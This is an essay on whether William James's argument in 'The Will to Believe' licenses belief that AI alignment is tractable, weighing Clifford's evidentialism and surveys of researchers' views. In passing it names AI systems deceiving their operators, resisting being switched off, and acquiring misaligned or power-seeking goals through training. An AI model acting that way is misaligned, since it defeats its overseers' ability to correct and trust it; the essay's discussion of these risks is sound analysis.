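# Does William James's "will to believe" license the belief that AI alignment is tractable?

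## What did James claim, and what are his conditions?

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher and psychologist William James argued that people may sometimes believe what their evidence does not establish, if the choice they face meets certain conditions. He had religious faith in mind, and later philosophers debating the essay have mostly discussed religion, friendship, mountaineering and medicine. Applying his argument to the belief that AI alignment is tractable is therefore a new step, and it needs a separate argument for each condition.

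Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. It is tractable, roughly, if people can achieve it with an effort they are able to make. Informed people disagree widely about whether it is, partly because developers can test only the systems they have, while the worry is about later systems that people may be unable to correct. Optimists expect present methods to improve along with the systems, while pessimists expect the methods to fail at about the point where nobody can undo the failure.

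### Clifford's principle

James was answering W. K. Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher who had argued the opposite two decades earlier in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). Clifford describes a shipowner who doubts whether an old emigrant ship is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. He sincerely believes the ship is safe when it sails. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths, and says he would be equally guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he formed his belief by stifling doubts he should have investigated. Clifford's general principle is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

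Most beliefs don't endanger lives as the shipowner's did, so Clifford needed a reason to extend his verdict to all of them. His reason is social. People who believe carelessly, even about trivial things, become credulous, and others then take less care to tell them the truth. He compares this with theft. The loss of the money may hurt no one, but a society whose members steal becomes a den of thieves. In the same way, a society whose members believe carelessly can lose the habit of testing what it hears.

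Clifford also considers the objection that the owner's belief was harmless and only his action was wrong, since he could have felt certain and still ordered an inspection. Clifford grants that the owner had a duty to inspect whatever he believed. But he thinks that someone who already believes, or merely wants to believe, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also says that we often have a duty to act on probabilities too weak to justify belief, because acting is how we get better evidence.

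Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, describes Clifford's principle as a moralized version of evidentialism, the view that one should believe only what one's evidence supports. Many evidentialists treat belief as a matter of degree. In the version Henry Jackman sets out in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* (1999), the firmness of a belief should be proportionate to the evidence for it. Philosophers now usually call this degree of confidence a credence and write it as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow thinks there is a 70% chance of rain.

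Suspending judgment means considering a claim without believing or disbelieving it. A juror who has heard the whole case and still cannot say whether the defendant did it has suspended judgment, unlike someone who never heard of the trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* uses this idea to state the rule that James attacks, which is that a person must suspend judgment about a claim they think exactly as likely to be true as false (a credence of 0.5).

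### James's thesis and his terms

James replies that our "passional nature not only lawfully may, but must, decide" between two propositions when the choice is what he calls a genuine option and the nature of the question prevents the intellect from settling it. "Passional nature" includes more than strong feeling. He lists fear and hope, prejudice, imitation, partisanship and the pressure of one's social set, and he thinks these already produce most of what anyone believes. His own audience, he says, believes in molecules and democracy largely because those opinions have prestige. He argues that our passional nature must decide because telling oneself to leave the question open is also a passional decision and carries "the same risk of losing the truth".

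The argument then depends on which options are genuine. James calls anything that someone may propose for belief a hypothesis, and he calls a hypothesis live if it strikes the person who hears it as a real possibility. His example is belief in the Mahdi, the awaited redeemer of Islamic tradition. He says this is not a real possibility for his New England listeners but is one for an Arab, even one who does not follow the Mahdi. Liveness therefore depends on the thinker as well as the hypothesis. James measures it by the thinker's willingness to act, and the maximum is a willingness to act irrevocably, which in practice amounts to belief.

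An option is a decision between two hypotheses, and a living option is one in which both are live. For James's audience, "Be a theosophist or be a Mohammedan" was a dead option, while "Be an agnostic or be a Christian" was a living one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term more strictly, counting a hypothesis as live for a person only if she lacks compelling evidence against it and it has some intuitive appeal for her. James's wording is more psychological, so a hypothesis that feels alive to someone who hasn't looked at the evidence could still count as live.

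An option is forced when one cannot avoid choosing. "Choose between going out with your umbrella or without it" is avoidable, because one can stay at home. The demand to love someone or hate him is also avoidable, because one can be indifferent. But James regards "Either accept this truth or go without it" as forced, because the two alternatives exhaust the possibilities. Whether this is fair to someone who suspends judgment is disputed, and *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) describes the forced choice as one between believing, disbelieving and suspending judgment.

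James illustrates a momentous option by imagining himself as Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian polar explorer, offering his listener a place on an expedition to the North Pole. The chance will probably not come again, and whoever declines it loses the prize as surely as someone who tries and fails. He calls an option trivial if the same chance will come again, if little depends on it, or if a person who chose badly can undo the choice. His example of a trivial option is a chemist who finds a hypothesis live enough to spend a year testing it. If the experiments are inconclusive, the chemist has lost only a year.

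Under that definition, any one of the three defects makes an option trivial, so a momentous option has to be all three of unique, weighty and hard to reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy joins these marks with "or" in its paraphrase, so that a large stake would be enough by itself. Far more decisions pass that looser test, including many that people can revisit next year. James's text supports the strict reading, and an argument that relies on his authority should meet it.

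A genuine option is living, forced and momentous. The remaining condition is that the question be evidentially open, meaning that evidence and argument do not settle it. James's phrase "by its nature" suggests questions that evidence could never settle. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's more generous reading, his argument needs only a present lack of adequate evidence, and the believer must abide by a preponderance of evidence if one turns up later. The permission is narrow on either reading. The encyclopedia's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) observes that where his conditions fail, James goes back to something close to evidentialism.

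### Truth and error

James's disagreement with Clifford rests on a distinction between two duties in matters of opinion, to know the truth and to avoid error, which James says people usually run together. Someone who rejects a falsehood doesn't thereby gain a truth, since they may come to believe another falsehood or nothing at all. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of course notes on the essay, illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. A person who cared only about having true beliefs would believe everything, including contradictions, so as to miss no truth, while a person who cared only about avoiding error would believe nothing.

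Real people fall somewhere between these extremes, and James denies that evidence can tell us where we should fall. How much error a person will risk for a truth depends on temperament. He says Clifford's advice to go without belief rather than believe a lie expresses a "private horror of becoming a dupe". James admits he shares this horror but thinks worse things can happen to a person. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. Later in the essay, he says he can see no proof that error through hope is so much worse than error through fear.

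This is a good reply to anyone who presents caution as neutral, but it does not show that boldness is wiser, because if the balance is a matter of temperament, Clifford is entitled to his own. James therefore also argues that a rule of thinking would be irrational if it absolutely prevented him from acknowledging certain kinds of truth that were really there. Allen Wood, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that any rule restricting belief, including James's own conditions, might shut us off from some truth. The encyclopedia answers that James has particular kinds of truth in mind. Some claims come true partly because people believe them, and for others the evidence may reach only those who already believe. Clifford's rule would shut a person out of both. This answer saves James's argument but narrows it, so that it supports belief only where there is some reason to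 think the claim is of one of these kinds.

Magnus (2020), in *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, separates two arguments in James's essay. One starts from the risk of error in any answer to an unsettled question. The other starts from beliefs that help to make themselves true, such as a climber's confidence before a dangerous leap. He thinks that either argument would refute Clifford's "always, everywhere" rule, but that they license different things.

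### Where James sides with Clifford

On scientific questions the two men mostly agree. James writes that when the choice between gaining a truth and losing it is not momentous, we can avoid error by waiting for objective evidence before making up our minds, and that in science this is almost always the case. He gives the example of Röntgen rays (X-rays, discovered only months before), and suggests that having a theory of them makes little difference to most of us. The facts of physical nature do not depend on us, and we seldom need to decide about them quickly. James considers such options trivial, hardly living for spectators, and seldom forced, so he thinks a "sceptical balance" is the wise attitude. He makes an exception for discovery, where an investigator with no interest in the result is useless. He thinks the best observer is eager for one side of the question but equally nervous about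 deceiving himself.

The concession is awkward for anyone who wants to use James to defend the belief that alignment is tractable. Whether a given method would control a very capable AI system seems at first to be a technical question whose answer doesn't depend on what anyone hopes. If it is an ordinary technical question, James's advice is to wait and keep weighing the reasons. The case for belief has to show that the question is not ordinary, on the grounds James names of urgency, stakes, and whether the outcome depends partly on what people do.

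James's remarks about science leave room for exceptions, since they describe how scientific questions usually are. Magnus discusses an exception that Alexander Klein proposed. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed peptic ulcers on excess stomach acid, while Barry Marshall suspected a bacterium. He and his collaborators had found a correlation, but the bacterium might have settled in stomachs that were already damaged, and attempts to infect piglets had shown no effect. Marshall's funding was running out, and without a breakthrough he would have had to look for work in private practice. He drank a vial of the bacteria and fell ill. Biopsies showed that the bacterium causes disease, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus concludes that Marshall faced a forced and momentous option, and that his belief was permissible before the evidence was sufficient.

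One might answer that Marshall did not believe the idea but only thought it promising enough for a man in his position to gamble on. Magnus tests this by asking what Marshall was prepared to do when his own career was not at stake. Before the experiment, Marshall was already recommending treatment for other people's ulcers based on his hypothesis, though senior colleagues were cool toward it. That is fair evidence that his credence was higher than theirs, but weaker evidence that he believed the hypothesis, because a doctor may recommend a treatment that he thinks is merely more likely than not to help. The example shows that a technical question can be pressing and momentous for the person working on it, but not quite that such a person has to believe anything to do the work well.

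### A right to believe

James's thesis doesn't oblige anyone to take a particular side, though its use of both "may" and "must" makes belief sound like a duty. He removes most of the ambiguity later in the essay by describing passion "both as an inevitable and as a lawful determinant of our choice". It is inevitable because, when the evidence runs out, even suspending judgment is a choice driven by our fears and hopes. It is lawful because nobody does wrong by choosing belief. He ends by asking believers and doubters not to veto one another's choices.

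James had once used stronger language, writing in an unsigned book review of 1875 that a person to whom belief in a supernatural order makes a practical difference is "in duty bound" to hold it. His friend Chauncey Wright objected. The philosopher Cheryl Misak thinks that Wright bullied James into disowning a view he still held, and that James meant to widen the notion of evidence to include a belief's effects on the believer's life. Jackman, in *Was William James an Evidentialist?*, concludes from Wright's letters that the fierce part of their quarrel was probably about a different review. James apparently gave up the word "duty" without a fight. Jackman adds that if James had counted our preferences as evidence, we should expect him to speak of a duty to follow them, but he regularly speaks of a right.

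James came to regret his title, and Jackman reports that James thought "The Right to Believe" would have been more appropriate. Koopman (2017), in *The Will, the Will to Believe, and William James*, finds these complaints in letters of 1901 and 1904 and in *Pragmatism* (1907), and notes that James never complained about the argument itself. In the 1904 letter, to the sociologist L. T. Hobhouse, James also protested that he had placed a great many restrictions on the permission to believe, which his critics kept overlooking.

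James's argument could at most permit researchers to believe that alignment is tractable, and it would equally permit them to believe that it is not. If the question is a genuine option and the evidence leaves it open, researchers do nothing wrong in holding either belief, and the argument gives neither side grounds for calling the other irrational.

The old title also suggests, wrongly, that people can believe whatever they choose. James calls this idea "simply silly". No effort of will could make his listeners believe that Abraham Lincoln's existence is a myth, or that the two one-dollar bills in their pocket add up to a hundred dollars. He likewise objects that Pascal's wager, the argument that one should bet on God because the possible winnings are infinite, persuades nobody who isn't already inclined towards the faith. Koopman explains what the will can still do using James's *Principles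 of Psychology* (1890), which describes willing as an effort of attention. When two ideas compete and neither prevails by itself, a person can hold one of them steadily in mind until it wins. This requires two live ideas, so James's permission is no use to someone who finds aligned superhuman AI as remote as his New England audience found the Mahdi, or to someone who cannot seriously imagine failure.

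## What exactly would one be believing, and for whom is it a live possibility?

James's argument concerns a choice between hypotheses, but people use phrases like "alignment is tractable" to make at least three different claims. Someone can accept one and reject another, and James's argument does not apply to all of them in the same way.

### Three claims

The solvability claim is that there is a feasible method for aligning very capable AI systems. The timely-success claim is that people will find such a method and use it before systems become too capable to correct. The contribution claim is that more work by a given person or group would noticeably raise the chance of timely success.

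Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on alignment, thinks people won't solve it in time, but he doesn't claim that solving it is impossible in principle. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, and he says the list is about what people are "not on course to solve in practice in time". The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds a similar but milder view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article from early 2026, reports that he thinks people could make safe, aligned AI but that companies won't do so without regulation.

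Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who has worked at two AI safety organisations, thinks that current strategies will be enough to solve alignment in time, but that the work he was doing would not contribute to that. He told Transformer that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

One can also accept the contribution claim while expecting failure. Suppose a researcher gives timely success a 10% chance and thinks a larger research effort would raise it to 15%. She expects failure, but she has good reason to think the extra work matters. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the contribution claim about humanity as a whole when he writes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". That doesn't commit him to any view about how hard people will try.

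The claims are still connected, because nobody can find a method that doesn't exist. The chance of timely success is the chance that alignment is solvable multiplied by the chance that, if it is, people find and use a solution in time. Someone who puts these chances at 0.9 and 0.2 should put timely success at 0.18. If greater effort would raise the second chance to 0.5, the chance of timely success rises to 0.45. But someone who puts solvability at 0.1 cannot put timely success above 0.1, however much effort she assumes.

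### Gold and friendship

Magnus's example of dissolving gold fits the solvability claim well. A person who believes that gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of two strong acids, may dissolve some because of that belief, but the gold would be soluble even if nobody believed it. Similarly, a researcher's confidence might lead her to a method for aligning very capable systems, but it can't make such a method possible. James says that in dealing with nature we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth".

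James's own example of the opposite case is the question "Do you like me or not?" Whether you like me often depends on whether I assume that you do and meet you halfway. If I wait for proof, you may never come to like me. Magnus calls this doxastic efficacy, the power of a belief to make its own truth more likely. He also considers a complicating objection, that I may at first believe only that you are "friend-apt", meaning a more promising friend than other people are. If that is a settled fact about you, my belief doesn't make it true. The belief leads me to spend time with you, and the friendship results from both that time and your being friend-apt.

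Timely success divides in the same way. Magnus discusses Barry Marshall, the doctor who infected himself to show that a bacterium causes ulcers, and isolates the belief that future research will prove the bacterium is the cause. That belief helped to make itself true, since Marshall probably would not have done the research without it. But it combines a fact about the bacterium with a prediction about human effort, and Marshall's confidence affected only the effort. Magnus says that we are really interested in the fact. With alignment the effort matters just as much, because a method can protect people only if someone finds it in time.

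The contribution claim also depends on what people do, though largely on what people other than the researcher do. A new way of overseeing AI systems raises the chance of success only if developers adopt it, and it adds little if another team would have found it a month later. A researcher can't change these facts by believing that her work matters, but she might work better for believing it, so her belief may have some effect on whether the claim is true.

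The difference matters because Magnus allows different reasons for belief in the two kinds of case. If a belief influences the outcome, the value of the outcome may count in favour of believing, as a climber's survival is a reason for her to believe that she can make the leap. If it has no influence, the only things that may count are what a person gains or loses by believing the claim if it is true, and what she gains or loses by believing it if it is false. So the horror of a world in which alignment is unsolvable is no reason to believe that alignment is solvable. It could be a reason to believe that alignment will be solved in time, but only as far as that belief changes what people do. Magnus adds that we need evidence to determine whether a belief has such an effect.

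### Aligned to what, how reliably, and by when?

All three claims assume that "aligned" means something definite. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that it does not. He considers two ways to tell whether a system is misaligned: by its consequences and by comparison with a target.

Judging alignment by consequences makes it impossible to test, because people can describe almost any bad result afterwards as something nobody intended. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. The system did well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to some great harm, anyone who looked only at results would have to call the system misaligned. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by considering what a person could have known when they acted,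 and Großmann thinks people should assess alignment the same way.

They would then need to fix a target in advance, and Großmann sees three difficulties in doing so. First, people disagree about what the target should be. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and a system can satisfy one of these while violating another. Second, even with an agreed target, someone has to know what an action will lead to. An AI system might help a drug company improve how a protein binds. That help would be harmless at the time but become dangerous if a new pathogen later turned out to rely on almost the same binding. Third, the target changes over time. Views about sexuality and acceptable speech have changed within decades, and AI systems may themselves change the preferences by which people judge them, which Großmann calls "performative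 target shift".

He finds the same problem in a much narrower task. Researchers trying to remove gender bias from a numerical representation of words broke the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They had to judge for themselves which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of the words' meaning.

Großmann discusses two replies. Gabriel and Keeling accept that people have different values and propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. Dai and Xiao argue that developers can manage conflicting objectives without first resolving the conflicts. Großmann agrees that inconsistency doesn't prevent people from building useful systems, but says someone still has to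 keep making choices about values.

Großmann's argument is stronger against alignment with "human values" than against the more modest aim of making a system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Intentions are ambiguous too, since they can include an explicit instruction, a broader goal or a result the user would have endorsed. But designers can remove much of the ambiguity by writing the target down beforehand. Großmann accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, although he doubts that anyone can verify alignment across open-ended conditions. The worst fears about AI also don't depend on a complete account of human values. A system that deceives its operators, or stops them from switching it off, has failed on almost any view of what they intended.

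The sentence "alignment is solvable" is too vague to test. This is a problem for anyone relying on James, because vagueness can make a question look as if evidence cannot settle it. If nobody has said what success would be, no result can count against the claim that it is achievable. James permits belief without sufficient evidence only on questions that stay open once they are stated clearly, so the believer first has to specify a target, a level of reliability and a date.

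People who work on alignment already choose different targets. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, separates goal alignment (whether the AI tries to accomplish the goal set before it) from value alignment (whether it holds to high-level principles in unfamiliar situations or when its objectives conflict). He regards value alignment as the important one in the long term. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, proposes an easier target in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He thinks humans need not align a superintelligence directly, but can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do it, and leave the harder problem to that model. Two people could therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether "alignment" is tractable, because one means Leike's target and the other means aligning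 a superintelligence directly.

Reliability needs a number. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, give an unusually exact example. They analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. Their definition has two thresholds:

- The training process must estimate how much a population values the system's behaviour with an error (ε) below 0.01.
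- The chance that the behaviour falls below an acceptable minimum under attack or in changed circumstances (δ) must be below 0.001.

They argue that meeting both thresholds for the whole world's population would take computing steps at least proportional to 2<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. Each added dimension doubles the work, so the task soon becomes impossible in practice. By their estimate, current methods achieve a δ of only 0.1 to 0.2, with an ε above 0.3 across cultures. But they also suggest relaxing the problem, for example by settling for about thirty values drawn from human rights or testing against a hundred realistic scenarios. Whether alignment is tractable therefore depends heavily on the standard. Theirs is far more ambitious than stopping a system from deceiving its operators, so their result does not show that this more modest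 aim is out of reach.

For a catastrophic failure, even 0.001 may be much too high. Großmann points out that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. One failure in a million uses means a thousand failures in a billion uses. Russell, quoted in Transformer, says companies would have to make AI systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to what people accept from nuclear reactors.

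The deadline separates timely success from solvability. If someone discovers a perfect method in 2060, alignment was solvable all along, but the discovery may come too late. "Before systems become too capable to correct" is hard to observe, so a testable version of the claim needs a deadline people can observe. For example, the claim could be that before AI systems carry out most AI research without human direction, every leading developer will be using a training method that keeps its systems from deceiving their overseers or resisting correction, with a yearly chance of catastrophic failure below one in a million. Optimists and pessimists could dispute each part of this version while still discussing the same claim.

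### Who finds success live, and who finds failure live

James measures liveness by a thinker's willingness to act, so it comes in degrees, and he sees "some believing tendency" wherever there is any such willingness. The option is living for a person only if they take both success and failure seriously. The researchers who argue about alignment were not answering James, so one has to infer how live each possibility is for them from what they write and do.

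Timely success is closest to a dead hypothesis at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI now holds that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence soon, with anything remotely like current methods, the most likely outcome is human extinction. In an earlier statement, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares titled their 2025 book on the subject *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Acting on this view, MIRI announced in 2024 that it was putting policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research, to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

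Solvability is still a live possibility for MIRI, however. In a 2026 statement that Großmann quotes, it calls for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which would be an odd condition to set if it thought the problem had no solution. Its staff also seem to regard timely success as a live possibility if the halt is long enough, since they are working to bring a halt about. But they find it nearly impossible to believe that people will align superintelligence at anything like the present pace.

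Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, takes both outcomes seriously. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but says he remains very worried about future ones. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Hubinger expects people to solve alignment if it is only as hard as the steam engine, but he thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo and sees little evidence to rule that out.

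Hubinger also gives numbers. At the start of 2024 he considered three ways in which training might produce a model with the wrong goals, and estimated the chance that each would prove catastrophic:

| Source of the wrong goals | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training that accidentally favours a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Not yet met in its hard form |
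| Extensive training on long tasks that reward gaining resources and power | 20–25% | Still the most concerning |

None of these figures is close to 0 or 1, and he gives no total for them. A year later, Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Klainerman also lists higher estimates from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These estimates differ in their time frames and conditions, so they can't be compared directly, but each leaves a substantial chance of survival.

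Leike is more hopeful. He wrote in January 2026 that alignment "increasingly looks solvable" and that he had never been so optimistic about it. In 2025 he was nervous enough about the misbehaviour of several new models to write an internal memo, but he says simple interventions then worked better than he had feared. Yet failure is a live possibility for him too. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models do, and that aligning systems beyond human understanding is an unsolved problem. He also distinguishes solvability from timely success, warning that a solvable problem still has to be solved and that rapid automation of AI research might leave little time to do so.

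The titles of the two essays therefore exaggerate the disagreement between Leike and Hubinger. Both think that current models behave fairly well and that the hardest test is still to come, and both want AI systems to take over much of alignment research. Hubinger puts more weight on the chance that the hard problems will arrive before we can trust those systems with them, so he wants people to work on these problems now.

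Others expect alignment to keep improving but doubt that it will improve fast enough. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a personal intuition that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants researchers to strengthen both while governments and companies find ways to slow down. He too treats timely success as a real possibility, but one that depends on a choice people have not yet made.

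For Garriga-Alonso, the hypothesis closest to dead is that alignment is seriously difficult. He argues that it is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times, learn from the failures and still be fine. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has moved in the same direction but not as far. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. People insure their houses against much smaller risks, so by James's test of willingness to act, a 5% chance of extinction can be very much a live hypothesis.

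### What larger groups of researchers think

Unlike the people above, most AI researchers have not spent years thinking about alignment. The best figures on how hard the wider field considers the problem come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In the autumn of 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some read a summary of Russell's argument that a very advanced AI would carry out people's requests to the letter, even when the result is not what they wanted, and then compared this problem with others in AI. Of these, 36% called it harder and a further 21% much harder. 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, though respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

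A majority of AI researchers did not regard alignment as easy. They may still have regarded it as tractable, since a problem can be harder than related problems and still be solvable through ordinary work. Of the 671 researchers who answered a question about concerns over future AI risks, 55% attributed those concerns to misunderstandings of AI research either to a large extent or almost entirely. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think that a problem is hard and that the public has misunderstood it.

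A larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026), analysed 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024 from people who had published AI papers. The researchers asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, but they did not ask how hard alignment is. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. One respondent wrote of being worried not about a superintelligent AI going rogue, but about how people would deploy much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit.

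O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology rather than as a potential superintelligence. Their question doesn't quite support that, because it records only what worries a person most, and someone who is most worried about fraud may still think that misaligned superintelligence is a real possibility. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it above 10%. So the danger was a live possibility for many researchers who would not have named it as their main worry.

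O'Donovan and colleagues object that the direct question treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that it comes from an organisation with a focus on existential risk. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that small changes of wording shift the answers and that experts on a subject often forecast it badly. Both surveys had low response rates, and both groups answered before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The surveys are better evidence of how divided the field was than of what researchers think at the end of 2026.

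### What liveness is worth

Familiarity with the subject seems to affect which hypotheses people find live. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many skilled researchers had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned about catastrophe. Grace and colleagues likewise found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher odds of an extremely bad outcome. These findings might mean that the arguments persuade those who study them, or equally that worried people are the ones who choose to study them.

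Either explanation would fit James's account. He says that a hypothesis is dead for us mostly because of an earlier action of our "willing nature", by which he means the feelings and social pressures that he thinks produce most belief. His example is telepathy. He thinks that scientists refuse to look at the evidence because they have no use for the idea, and that a scientist who saw a use for it might have examined the evidence and found it good enough. The example no longer works well as a defence of telepathy, but the mechanism is familiar. A company that sells AI systems has a use for the belief that it can align them, while an organisation that has spent years warning of catastrophe has a use for the opposite belief. Each can make the other side's hypothesis feel absurd to its own staff.

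This makes it hard to see why liveness should count for anything. In a Harvard course handout, *Introduction* (2011), the philosopher Selim Berker objects that it is very obscure what liveness is and why it is relevant to what a person should believe. The alignment debate supports his charge of obscurity. James measures liveness by action, but in this debate opposite beliefs have led to the same action. MIRI shifted its effort away from technical alignment research because it thought success too unlikely, while Garriga-Alonso left such work because he thought success likely enough already. High stakes also distort the measure, since a person may devote a career to a project she thinks will probably fail.

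Berker is also right that the feeling of real possibility is not evidence. If a researcher finds timely success vivid because all her colleagues do, that doesn't make it more likely. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia's stricter definition, a hypothesis is live only if the thinker lacks compelling evidence against it. Adopting this definition could repair the condition, but liveness would then overlap with James's separate requirement that the evidence leave the question open, and would add only the intuitive appeal that Berker finds irrelevant.

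Liveness works better as a description of whom James's argument can help. He uses it that way himself, telling anyone in his audience for whom religion could not possibly be true that they "need go no farther". For Hubinger, Leike and Pachocki, the choice between believing in timely success and believing in failure is a living one. It is barely living for MIRI, which finds success barely credible unless governments impose a halt, or for Garriga-Alonso, who finds failure barely credible. Someone who reached such a view without studying the opposing arguments can remedy that by studying them, and the dead hypothesis may become live. If they have studied the arguments and still find one answer incredible, James gives them no reason to change their mind.

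## Can one suspend judgment on how hard alignment is?

A researcher who takes both success and failure at alignment seriously has a living option in James's sense. A genuine option must also be forced, meaning that she can't avoid choosing. But she seems able to avoid it easily, by saying that she doesn't know whether people will align very capable AI systems in time and getting on with her work.

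### The dilemma

In the Harvard handout, Berker turns this into a dilemma for James. James has to say whether suspending judgment counts as one of the choices, and either answer seems to ruin his argument. Berker doesn't discuss AI, but the same dilemma applies to the timely-success claim.

Suppose the option is between believing that alignment will succeed in time and believing that it won't. A person can decline to believe either, even though one of the two claims must be true. James gives "Either call my theory true or call it false" as an example of an avoidable option, because his listener may decline to judge. By the same standard, the choice between optimism and pessimism about alignment is avoidable, so his permission to believe without sufficient evidence doesn't apply to it.

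Suppose instead that the option is between believing in timely success and not believing in it, so that a person who suspends judgment has chosen not to believe. This is the form James prefers, "accept this truth or go without it", and nobody can avoid the choice. But his permission to believe also requires that the intellect be unable to settle the matter, and a follower of Clifford has an answer for every state of the evidence. One should believe in timely success if the evidence clearly favours it, disbelieve if the evidence clearly tells against it, and suspend judgment if the evidence is balanced or too thin. So the evidence always settles what to believe, even when it doesn't settle whether alignment will succeed.

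Feldman (2006) similarly argues in *Clifford's principle and James's options* that, on one central reading of James's terms, there are no genuine options that a person cannot decide on intellectual grounds. He accepts that there are such cases on another reading, but says that James's objection to Clifford is then needlessly complex, because genuine options and undecidable questions play no crucial role in it. The alignment case shows why one might think so. If "undecidable" means only that the evidence doesn't reveal whether alignment will succeed, the question may well be undecidable. But Clifford knew that people face such questions, and he told them to suspend judgment. James has to show that they may believe anyway, and calling the option living, forced and momentous doesn't show that.

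### Does the evidence always pick one attitude?

The dilemma depends on the assumption that every body of evidence supports exactly one response. Magnus rejects this assumption because he thinks the amount of evidence needed for belief depends on how a person balances James's two duties. If the evidence made timely success 80% likely, a bold person might believe it would happen while a cautious one suspended judgment, and neither would have misread the evidence.

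Blake Roeber's *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will* gives an example of evidence that improves gradually. You see a brownish object in a distant tree. Your daughter says it is a bird and your son says it is a piece of trash, so you walk towards it, and it flies away. You should suspend judgment at the start and believe your daughter by the end. As Jackson explains Roeber's idea in *The Case for Epistemic Options*, at some point in between the evidence supports believing and suspending equally well, so you may do either.

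These cases help only someone who already has fairly good evidence for timely success. At 40%, no sensible threshold would permit belief. Jackson argues, more boldly, that the same evidence can permit a person to believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. In one of her examples, an investor is considering a fast-growing startup with a strong founding team and money committed by experienced investors. But the market is crowded, the company makes no profit, and some of its growth figures may be inflated. Trusted advisers disagree. Jackson thinks the investor could rationally believe that the company will succeed, believe that it will fail, or leave the question open, because nothing determines how to combine such different kinds of evidence. She expects similar cases in long-term technology forecasts, including those about AI.

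Evidence about alignment is mixed in the same way. It includes the behaviour of current models, theoretical arguments about later ones, and the opinions of experts who disagree. If Jackson is right, James escapes the dilemma. But she acknowledges that most philosophers reject options of this kind, and she postpones the objection that the investor ought to suspend judgment to a later chapter. The objection looks strong in a case like alignment, because someone who finds the arguments for success and for failure equally compelling, and can't weigh them against each other, doesn't know which outcome to expect. Even if Jackson can answer it, a researcher may still suspend judgment, since that is one of the three permitted responses.

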